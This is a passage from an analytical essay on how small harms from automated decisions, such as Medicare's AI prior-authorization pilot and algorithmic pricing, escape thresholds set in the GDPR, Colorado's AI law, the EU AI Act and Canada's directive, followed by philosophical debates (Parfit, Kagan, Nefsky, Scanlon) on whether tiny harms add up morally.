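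Prior authorization paperwork is a small burden each time. A typical US medical practice completes 39 requests a week, which takes nearly 13 hours, according to figures in AJMC, a journal on managed care. At about 20 minutes per request, a million requests would take some 330,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 165 full-time employees, even if the insurer approved all of them. No single request would justify an investigation, and a count of denials would not measure the time spent on paperwork.

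Patients spend time too. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, used to drive two and a half hours each way every three months for an injection in his back. KFF Health News reports that on one trip in February he learned he now needed approval first, so he had to make the trip again, for a total of ten hours on the road. Innovaccer told the Ohio State Medical Association (2026) that it received 80 to 100 calls and messages every weekday, 70% of them from people asking what had happened to a request.

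Delay is harder to classify, because its seriousness depends on its length and the patient's condition. The companies are supposed to answer within three days. In early February, 459 cases in New Jersey were still waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, according to Hanson. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, released by Senator Cantwell's office, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. The senator opposes the program and the survey came from the hospitals' association, but Medicare's letters confirm that there were serious backlogs.

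A patient with a broken vertebra can spend a six-week wait in severe pain. Doctors in Ohio reported patients crying at their bedsides because they had heard nothing about a spinal procedure. A New Jersey physician told KFF Health News that one patient went to hospital for more expensive care before the approval came. Cases like these are better considered individually, alongside wrongful denials, with only the short waits and the paperwork added together.

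Doctors' reports suggest that prior authorization sometimes causes serious harm. *Medicare's new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*, in the Kiowa County Press, reports that more than a quarter of US physicians say it has led to a serious problem for one of their patients, such as a hospital stay or permanent damage. The figure comes from the American Medical Association, which campaigns against the practice. It is also a share of physicians, each of whom may have hundreds or thousands of patients, so it doesn't show how often a request ends badly.

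### How few people appeal

Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, has used prior authorization for much longer, so more is known about its appeals. Its plans denied 4.1 million requests in 2024 (Terzo, 2026, *Advantage Plans Said No 4.1 Million Times in 2024*). Patients or their doctors appealed about one denial in ten, and four out of five appeals succeeded. Roughly 330,000 denials were therefore reversed, and 3.7 million were never appealed.

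Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, takes the high rate of reversals as a sign that insurers should have approved the care in the first place. This may be true of many of the denials that patients appealed, but it doesn't follow that 80% of all denials were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor with time to help. An appeal may also succeed because the doctor sends a missing record, and the original denial may have been reasonable without it. An insurer may also give in because fighting the appeal would cost more than the treatment.

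Examining the denials themselves gives a better estimate of the error rate. A federal review in 2022 found that 13% of denied requests had met Medicare's rules, according to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*. That figure is compatible with a much higher success rate on appeal. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 130 of them wrongly. If 80 of those 130 patients appeal, along with 20 of the other 870, and every appeal is decided correctly, 80% of appeals will succeed.

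If 13% of the denials in 2024 were also wrong, there were about 530,000 wrongful denials. Even if every successful appeal corrected one of them, some 200,000 would have stood. The number could be higher, because some successful appeals must have overturned denials that were reasonable when the insurer made them.

Comparing reversal rates between insurers has the same weakness. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) describes a Bloomberg analysis of five large insurers' data for 2025. Patients won about half of their appeals overall, but in some plans they won nine out of ten. A plan with a 90% reversal rate may make more mistakes than the others, may concede more readily, or may have an appeals process so difficult that only people with overwhelming evidence use it.

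Potter points out that many people don't appeal because they don't know they can. Others are too ill or tired, or would rather pay. In Smuha's terms, the failure to appeal is a threshold problem when the sum is small and a knowledge gap when the patient can't tell why the insurer denied the claim. According to the ProPublica investigation, a Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a denial from the company's automated check.

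A company that learns of its errors only through appeals can badly misjudge its own performance. In the example of 1,000 denials, it finds 80 of its 130 mistakes. If it then introduces a longer appeal form and half of the patients who would have won an appeal give up, it finds only 40. Its recorded errors halve, although its decisions are no more accurate than before. If it retrains its software on successful appeals, the software will learn mostly from the cases of patients with the time and help to appeal, and may keep making the same mistakes about everyone else.

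Appeals also reveal only wrongful refusals, because nobody appeals when an unnecessary injection is approved. In moderation, people can report a harmful post that was left up, but only if they see it. Checking a random sample of all decisions, including approvals, would catch some of the errors that appeals and reports miss.

There is little public evidence on appeals in WISeR itself. KFF Health News reported in June that doctors were filing more appeals but gave no total, and Medicare said only that it had planned for a possible change in the number. That month, Democrats in Congress asked the agency for more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). Humata's chief executive told Think Global Health that Medicare tracks how many requests fail across the whole program. The agency may therefore already have the total that outsiders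 have been trying to work out.

### Treatments that nobody requests

If a doctor expects a denial, or doesn't want to spend 20 minutes on a form, the patient may never hear about the treatment. No request is then made, so there is no denial to appeal. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that lawmakers raised this concern about WISeR before it had produced any results.

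Neprash and Barnett measured the combined effect of denials, delays and missing requests by counting the treatments patients received. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot began. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that, in the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from the trend elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments.

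As with prices, the baseline matters. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that, before adjustment, injections fell by only 7% in the pilot states but rose by 14% elsewhere. Comparing the pilot states only with their own previous year would have missed most of the difference. The researchers also found no significant change in the use of treatments that Medicare had planned to include in the pilot but never did, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop in the treatments it covered. The records weren't limited to Medicare patients, so the drop among the people whom the pilot covered may have been larger.

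The effect shrank in the second three months. Doctors may have learned what the companies wanted to see, or patients who had been waiting may have got their treatment. If so, part of the early drop was delayed treatment. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly, and that the pilot could add a lot of work while changing little about who gets care.

Neprash and Barnett can't yet tell whether the 15% drop mostly prevented injections that would have done nothing, which would be a success, or injections that would have relieved someone's pain, which would be a serious failure. To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients who went without the injections, including those whose doctors never sent a request.

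## Thresholds set for one decision or one system

Most laws that require human involvement in automated decisions apply the requirement to a single decision or a single system. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a new Colorado law assess each decision separately, while the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian government directive classify whole systems. These rules can help someone whose loan or job application a computer has rejected, but none would require anyone to examine the retailer's five cents.

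### Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the case of a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

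A decision is still solely automated if a clerk merely signs whatever the software produces. Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider the relevant data. The 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim would hardly meet that standard. But the article doesn't apply if a reviewer considers each case properly, even if the reviewer agrees with the software nearly every time.

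A decision has legal effects if, for example, it ends a contract or refuses a benefit. The regulation's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. The guidelines add that personalised prices could qualify if they are so high that they effectively bar someone from buying something, but an extra five cents on a carton of milk would not meet that threshold.

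### A credit score that decided a loan

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind their score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it didn't make decisions and that the bank had made this one.

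The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court also pointed out that SCHUFA's reading would leave applicants without an explanation, because only the bank would owe them one and it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they have never objected.

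Two companies therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having one calculate the score and the other make the formal decision. The judgment also brings the rule a little closer to covering a whole scoring policy, since SCHUFA scores millions of people by the same method. But SCHUFA's scoring falls under Article 22 only because being refused a loan is serious for each applicant. If lenders used the scores to charge 10 million borrowers two euros more a year, the borrowers would pay an extra 20 million euros a year in total, but the article probably wouldn't apply to any of them.

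Violations of Article 22 can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an 825 million euro fine against Uber to automated decisions under the article.

### The Council's position of October 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the contract exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision. A bank that refuses loans automatically, for example, would no longer have to explain why it couldn't use a loan officer. The proposal left the threshold unchanged, so it would not affect decisions with small effects.

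Member states seem to want to leave Article 22 unchanged. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, reports that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped the revision of the article. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* lists the position's main changes to the GDPR, which include new rules on pseudonymised data and on the use of sensitive data to train AI models. The list contains no change to Article 22, though a news summary could omit a smaller amendment.

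None of the package is law yet. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, and it had none by late October, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, so the article could still change.

### Colorado replaces its first law

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It applied to "high-risk" systems, those that make or heavily influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. A system came under the law because its individual decisions were serious, but many of the duties concerned the whole system. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists a duty of care to avoid discrimination, risk management programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney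 general.

The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations about its complexity, and legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block it, and the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement while a judge considered the case. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

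The new law drops those four duties. Instead, a company must give notice before it uses software to "materially influence" a consequential decision, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. The person can then have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, and must consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output.

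Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action, unless the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

EPIC, a privacy group, regards the abandoned duties as important safety requirements. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies, calls them burdensome. For small effects, the main loss is probably the impact assessment, which would have been a chance to consider all of a system's decisions together. However, the old law was mainly about discrimination, so a company that overcharged everyone equally might have passed its assessment without totaling the overcharges.

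Companies will still have to keep records for three years, which may include software versions and logs of changes. An investigator could use these to find out when a policy changed. In August, the attorney general's office published draft rules that go slightly further (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026). They say developers should tell their customers how to monitor the software, including "as appropriate" by collecting and analysing aggregate data. These instructions would not themselves oblige customers to do the analysis. From 2028, the attorney general will report to legislators every year, but on the number of enforcement actions rather than on aggregate data from the software.

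### The retailer's five cents in Colorado

The new law treats some price differences as adverse outcomes. The price or other terms must be "materially less favorable" than those that similar people receive, and the difference must be likely to materially limit, delay, effectively deny or otherwise fundamentally alter someone's access to education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.

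The five-cent increase meets no part of this test. Groceries aren't on the list, all the retailer's customers pay the same price, and a price of $2.05 doesn't keep anyone from buying milk. The law also applies only to technology that processes personal data and helps make a decision about an individual. Software that sets one price for everyone may need no personal data.

Rents are a harder case because housing is on the list, and the estimated $70 a month that RealPage's software adds could well make some apartments unaffordable for a tenant. But the software recommends a rent for a type of apartment, whoever the tenant is. If all applicants face the same higher rent, none of them has received worse terms than a similar person. This law might therefore not have required any notices, despite an estimated total of $3.8 billion in extra rent.

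A landlord who treats tenants differently is more likely to be covered. In one example in the August draft, a tenant has to pay a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because software gave them a high risk score. The tenant is entitled to an explanation that includes the score. If the rent is $1,500, the tenant pays an extra $1,500. Suppose the software instead adds $15 to each of the deposits of 1,000 tenants with high scores. The landlord collects ten times as much extra money, but $15 will rarely stop anyone from renting an apartment, so the tenants probably get no explanation.

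Companies also find the clause hard to interpret. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, told the state it was unclear whether the clause covered software that only influences prices, such as programs that handle medical billing or set insurance rates.

The law does not cover much of the other software in the earlier examples. It excludes advertising, product recommendations, search and content moderation. It also largely exempts health insurers, because it treats insurers subject to the state's existing insurance rules as compliant and exempts most organisations that are subject to federal health privacy law. It would therefore probably not cover Cigna's batch denials, although each one concerned a particular patient and some of the bills may have been large.

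### Whether the software made a difference

A rule about a single automated decision needs a way to tell whether the software determined the outcome. California's new rules, which also apply from January 2027, cover only software that replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a system is outside those rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

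Colorado's law can apply even when a person decides. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, but as Byte Back (2026) notes, the definition doesn't address the human's role. A company can therefore avoid California's rules by adding a competent reviewer, but may still have to give an explanation under Colorado's.

Colorado's revised draft rules of 6 October would presume that software influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company could rebut this, for instance by showing that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with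 causation. A trained reviewer may agree with the software simply because both are right.

This objection is fair, and it can be impossible to settle for a single case. Suppose software recommends that a landlord reject 1,000 applicants, and the staff reject 950 of them. If staff who can't see the recommendations reject only 700 out of 1,000 similar applicants, the software probably changed about 250 outcomes, but nobody can tell which ones. The law gives rights to people whose outcome the software affected, while the best evidence of its effect concerns the whole group. A presumption avoids this problem, but it means that some people the software didn't affect will also receive explanations.

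Crenshaw also wants the state to confirm that the law doesn't cover tools that apply fixed criteria, such as a minimum income, because the tools have no discretion. The company still has discretion in setting those criteria, though. If a landlord raises the minimum income from $3,000 to $3,200 a month, applicants who earn between those amounts no longer qualify. Exempting the tool would exclude from the law the kind of policy whose total effect is easiest to calculate.

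The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt the final rules. Crenshaw reports that the office plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

### What counts as one decision

Even a rule that considers only one person can produce different results depending on how it divides that person's treatment into decisions. Suppose software that sets warehouse workers' bonuses for each task gives one worker 20 cents less per task than colleagues who do the same work. At 40 tasks a day and 250 days a year, that worker loses $2,000 a year.

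If each bonus counts as a decision, the worker is subject to 10,000 decisions a year, none with a serious effect. If the decision is the software's choice of a lower rate for this worker, there is only one, and it costs the worker $2,000. Colorado's law covers employees' pay, so the worker's right to an explanation could depend on which description the attorney general accepts.

The second description seems more sensible, because the worker experiences the lower rate as a pay cut and the employer can change it in one step. SCHUFA gives some support to a broad reading in Europe, since the Court found a decision at an earlier stage than the company had claimed. But even a broader reading covers only the combined effects on one person.

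### Who benefits from a rule about one decision

This kind of rule can help the affected person a great deal. Suppose an employer's software rejects an applicant because a database wrongly shows that their last job lasted two months instead of two years. Under Colorado's law, the applicant can learn what part the software played, have the date corrected and ask for a person to reconsider. They can do this without showing that anyone else was harmed, and without an estimate of a baseline.

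The employer also knows who it owes the duty to and when it begins. An official can check the file to see whether the explanation went out within 30 days. Such a rule works equally well for an employer that rejects 50 people a year, where a statistical study of the software might be useless.

The drawback is that people can review individual cases without ever reviewing the rule. If one database error affects 5,000 applicants and 100 request a review, the reviewers may correct those 100 files without learning about the other 4,900. A good employer will notice the pattern and fix the database, but an employer can meet its duty to each of the 100 applicants without doing so.

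When the effects are below the threshold, there isn't even a file to review, and the company may never calculate the total.

### The AI Act's list

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, avoids the need to judge each decision by classifying systems in advance. Apart from AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list covering eight areas:

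- biometrics, such as facial recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and democratic processes

The uses within these areas are fairly specific. The employment section includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and the essential services section includes credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

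Companies that make high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people may not catch many errors, but their power to stop the system is broader than a right to review one case.

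However, the overseers don't have to work out the system's total cost to everyone it affects. Their task is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a system works as its maker intended and takes a little money from each person, that task may give them no reason to intervene.

The Act's list includes software that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but it leaves out most other pricing, including that of groceries, petrol and apartments. The high-risk rules therefore wouldn't apply to the retailer's system.

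The list covers some ranking systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not others. In 2023, the European Parliament also wanted to include the recommendation systems of the largest social networks, but negotiators left these out of the final law. Separate EU rules require those platforms to assess the risks they create for society. The list does include systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. But the experiments on X show that a ranking rule can shift political opinions as a side effect, and a company whose rule did so could say that it intended only to keep people reading.

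The number of people affected does matter at one point, when the European Commission decides whether to add a use to the list. The Commission must then consider how widely organisations use the system and whether it could harm many people. It can add a use that is at least as risky as those already listed, but only within the eight existing areas. Some kinds of pricing might fall under access to essential services, but an ordinary supermarket's prices probably wouldn't, and covering those would require new legislation.

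The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses on the list. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) describes the May agreement on a package that included changes to these duties, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval in June. Until December 2027, an applicant whom software rejects in Europe can rely on Article 22 but not on the AI Act's oversight duty.

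### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government uses a score instead of a list. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants to automate administrative decisions must first complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score, and its percentage of the maximum determines which of four levels applies.

| Level | Score | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision |
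|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

Higher levels also bring stricter requirements for outside review, explanations and other matters. Under the original directive, the head of the department had to approve a Level III system before it could operate, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Senior people therefore had a say over the whole system, in addition to the requirement that a person decide each case.

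The questionnaire covers the kind of decision, the data, the software, and how serious and long-lasting the effects on people are likely to be. It also covers safeguards, such as consultation and testing for bias. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards receives a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system that starts at 55% can drop from Level III to Level II, and the department then no longer needs a person to make the final decision. Although the safeguards lower the score, a mistake may affect the person concerned just as severely.

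The questionnaire doesn't appear to score how many people a system will affect. Suppose two departments use similar software for similar grants, and each wrongly denies $50 to 1% of its applicants. One department receives 300 applications a year, so its three errors cost applicants $150. The other receives 3 million a year, so its 30,000 errors cost applicants $1.5 million. Both systems could easily end up at Level II.

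The directive defines the levels partly by effects on communities, so officials could consider a program's scale when judging how serious its effects are. But two officials might do this differently, and one who considers only the typical applicant could reasonably call a $50 loss minor in both cases.

One reason not to let the number of recipients determine the level is that a person who wrongly loses a disability benefit needs the same protection whether the program has 300 recipients or 3 million. If a program could get a lower level just for being small, its recipients might lose their right to a human decision. A separate measure of total effect would avoid this, because a department could then have extra duties for a large program without having fewer for a small one.

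### Splitting a system into parts

A company can sometimes escape a rule about systems by dividing a system so that no part meets the definition. It may also divide a system for ordinary reasons, such as buying software from a specialist. SCHUFA and the banks had divided the work for years, and the applicant got no explanation, whatever the companies' motives.

The AI Act gives companies some reason to split a system into smaller ones. A system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and performs only a limited task, such as converting documents into a standard format or preparing material for a human assessment. The maker first judges for itself whether its system qualifies. An employer could therefore buy one program to extract facts from applications, a second to check them and a third to compare past hiring decisions, and each maker could claim the exemption.

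The Act limits this exemption by treating a system for a listed use as high-risk whenever it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate, for example, their work performance, reliability or behaviour. Ranking job applicants without profiling them is hard. The exemption is more useful for programs that supply information for the ranking, but errors in those programs can be just as damaging.

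Suppose a benefits office uses three programs in sequence. The first reads claimants' documents, the second matches them to tax records, and the third calculates the payment. Each makes an error in 1% of cases. If the errors are independent and any one of them leads to a wrong payment, the office gets 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of its payments wrong. With a million claimants, that is roughly 30,000 people, but someone assessing any single program would expect 10,000.

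Colorado's law partly addresses this problem by covering companies that make components for systems that influence consequential decisions, unless they don't know their components are used that way. The August draft would also require a company that builds on other companies' software to collect their documentation and pass it on. This should help the final user learn how the parts work, although nobody has to test them together.

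A company might also divide the influence among many scores. A lender that combines 50 scores, each with 2% of the weight, could claim that none is more than a trivial factor. The attorney general would probably reply that the combined score is the output that matters, and judging by SCHUFA, a European court would probably reject the claim too.

Dividing a million customers between two systems, by contrast, would gain a company nothing under Canada's levels, the AI Act's list or Colorado's test, because none of them depends on how many people a system affects. California's rules do use size. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they cover only businesses that have revenue of about $28 million a year, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

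That is a sensible way to spare small businesses, but many of them can use the same policy. Suppose 20 independent landlords each have 60,000 tenants and applicants on file and use the same vendor's screening software with the same settings. If none meets either of the other conditions, all 20 are exempt, even though the software makes decisions about roughly 1.2 million people. Landlords of that size would usually exceed the revenue limit, but a business with cheaper services might not. A rule that counted everyone subject to the vendor's settings would include all 1.2 million. It would have to place the duty on the vendor, because none of the vendor's customers can see the total.

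### Several systems and the same people

Small effects from separate systems can also add up for the same people, even when nobody has split up a decision or a system. Suppose a household deals with 20 companies, including its bank, phone provider and supermarket, and each company's software adds a dollar a month to the household's bill. The household pays $240 more a year. Each company can accurately report an effect of $12, and each may have no obligations under a rule that applies only from $100. Somebody would have to look at the household's bills together to discover the problem.

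Exclusion can accumulate in the same way, as it did for the applicants whom pymetrics rejected for every position. An employer that checks its own system may find an acceptable rejection rate but cannot tell that the same people were also rejected elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues could find this out only because they had the vendor's records.

Some effects appear only when systems interact. At the German petrol stations, margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing software. An inspector who tested one station's program by itself, or against a competitor with no software, would probably have found no effect on margins and could reasonably have approved it, and then approved the program at the station next door.

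## Whether very small harms should be added together

Article 22, the AI Act and the Canadian directive all leave the retailer's 100 million dollars uncounted. That is a serious gap only if the total matters morally, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does. The first is that an act can't be wrong if nobody could notice its effect on them. The second is that no number of ten-dollar losses is as serious as one person's death. Someone can reject the first claim and accept the second, and philosophers have mostly used different examples to argue about them.

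### Parfit's torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then reorganise so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but each torturer can truthfully say that no victim would notice if that torturer stayed at home.

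Parfit thinks the torturers act just as wrongly after the change, and offers two explanations. The simpler one is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer then adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, which totals as much as one torturer used to inflict on one victim. The other explanation is that the torturers together cause severe pain, and each is wrong to take part.

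Parfit argues that people can be harmed in ways they don't notice. He describes a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared equally among a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he won't notice if he already has a tenth of a pint. If unnoticed changes made no difference, 101 pints would relieve the men's thirst no better than 100, 102 no better than 101, and so on up to 1,000. A whole pint would then do no more for a thirsty man than a tenth of one, which is absurd. One could avoid this conclusion by denying that a series of "no better than" comparisons implies the same comparison between the first and last amounts. But Parfit argues that the torturers in his related example, who each increase their victims' pain by an unnoticeable amount, would still be acting wrongly.

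The simpler explanation implies that a torturer can act wrongly even when acting alone, by making pain unnoticeably worse. In Parfit's example, only one torturer comes to work one morning, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. This torturer turns every switch once, making each victim's pain unnoticeably worse. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed, so he preferred to rely on what the torturers do together.

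That explanation has problems too. Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, points out that a torturer whose turn makes no difference can ask why that turn belongs to the set of acts that cause the harm. Parfit later withdrew the appeal to the group in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), and argued that we never need it.

### Kagan's chickens

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argues that people who say their act makes no difference are usually ignoring a small chance of a large effect. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm. But a shopper who doesn't know how many others will buy has a 1-in-25 chance of causing an order for 25 more chickens, so the expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. If the crate holds 100, the chance is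 1 in 100 and the expected effect is still one chicken.

The torture machine is harder, because no single turn of the switch seems to trigger anything, but Kagan replies that one must. If someone asks the victim "Are you in pain?", the answer is "no" when the machine is off and "yes" at full power. Somewhere in between, one more turn must change the answer, if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one, and Kagan takes this to show a change in how the victim feels. But an answer can change without the feeling changing. Someone who sorts a long row of almost identical paint samples has to stop calling them red at some point, even if no two neighbouring samples look different. Gunnemyr (2024) says in *Making a vague difference* that Nefsky has found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but has not shown that its conclusion is false.

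In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Mark Budolfson (2018) argues that a single purchase can be much less likely to change production than expected-consequences arguments assume. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour who burns them for heat. If sales ever exceed 18,000, Richard will print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, it would need a 1-in-5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000. Given the sales history, the chance is practically zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains are full of such buffers, including unsold meat that goes into dog food.

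Brian Hedden answers in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers move the thresholds further apart without removing them, so crossing one may have a larger effect. Slightly lower profits may also affect investment years later. But Hedden accepts that shoppers who know they are far from any threshold can't rely on Kagan's argument. The expected effect of one more purchase therefore depends on what the buyer knows about the market.

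Nefsky proposes that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) contrasts the pints of water with a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. Two hikers are starving, and three passers-by have five dollars, ten dollars and a quarter respectively. The first two can buy three bars between them, and adding the quarter is useless. Nefsky thinks a pint in the cart is different because it can make progress towards relieving the men's thirst while the outcome is still open. In *The problem of collective impact*, Asker (2023) argues that this account fails by Nefsky's own standards.

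### One company with all the switches

The retailer doesn't need any of these theories to know whether it made a difference. It chose one setting, and without that setting its customers would have kept 100 million dollars. Describing the policy as 2 billion separate acts, each too small to matter, is no defense, because a torturer in the Bad Old Days could say the same about a thousand turns of one switch. It also doesn't matter here whether pain can get worse unnoticed, since a customer who pays five cents more without noticing still has five cents less.

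Companies that control a whole policy also have to consider very small chances of harm. Parfit gives the example of engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If 100 reactors each have 10,000 parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, there will be about one catastrophe a day. A moderation company that applies the same software to millions of accounts is in the engineers' position, though with less at stake.

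However, the retailer differs in an important way from the torturer in the Bad Old Days, whose victim ends the day in severe pain. Each of the retailer's customers ends the year ten dollars poorer. The retailer is most like the torturer who comes to work alone, because each is the only agent and the total harm is large only when added up across people. Although the retailer can't deny that its policy made a difference, it can still say that the difference was small for everyone.

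### When many firms each add a little

Kagan also describes thousands of factories whose tall chimneys scatter poison so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. People fall ill from the combined poison, yet each owner can say that one molecule more or less is harmless.

Money is usually different, because each of the 20 companies that add a dollar a month to a household's bills takes 12 dollars a year whatever the others do, and is responsible for that amount. The puzzle returns when the harm occurs only past a certain limit. Suppose ten insurers' referral systems each send 25 patients away from the clinic that has 1,200 patients and needs 1,000 to stay open. The clinic loses 250 patients and closes. Any of the insurers can point out that, without its 25, the clinic would still have lost 225 and closed.

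Kagan's argument applies if the insurer doesn't know what the others are doing. Suppose it thinks they are equally likely to divert any number of patients from 0 to 499. Diverting its own 25 will close the clinic if the others divert between 176 and 200, which has a 5% chance of happening. If about 1,000 people would then lose their clinic, the expected number who lose it because of the insurer is 50, twice the number it diverts. But if the insurer knows that the others will divert 225, it can expect its own 25 to have no effect on whether the clinic survives, as Budolfson would point out. Nefsky might say that while the clinic's future is undecided, each referral still helps to close it.

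For policy, it may be more useful to ask who could prevent the result. Political theorist Elizabeth Kahn's *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (2023) studies harms that arise from many uncoordinated acts and are worse than the sum of the wrongs traceable to each act. Kahn argues that people's main duty is to help create bodies that can prevent such harms. If serious harm is close and there isn't time for that, they should also hold back from contributing to it where this could help. The insurers could, for example, report their referrals to a health authority that sees the clinic's total.

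A company with a single pricing policy can already make decisions about its prices as a whole, so it is not a case of this kind. The same is largely true of landlords who use the same vendor's software to set their rents, because the vendor chooses the rule they share.

### The technician and the football match

None of this shows that many small losses can together outweigh one large loss. The chapter *Defence Against Parfit’s Torturers* considers an extreme version of the question and suggests that someone about to inflict a tiny harm on each of a great many people could, in some cases, be liable to be killed in their defence.

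The best-known example on the other side comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones, a technician, is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, with a crushed hand, and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free Jones only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, during a World Cup match that has an hour left. If they wait until the match ends, Jones's injury won't get worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should turn off the transmitter at once, whether one million people are watching or a hundred million.

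Scanlon judges a principle by the objections that individuals could make to it on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of severe pain, while each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football and cannot add the other viewers' disappointment to their own. Numbers can still matter when individual objections are equally strong, so Scanlon would save two people from death rather than one.

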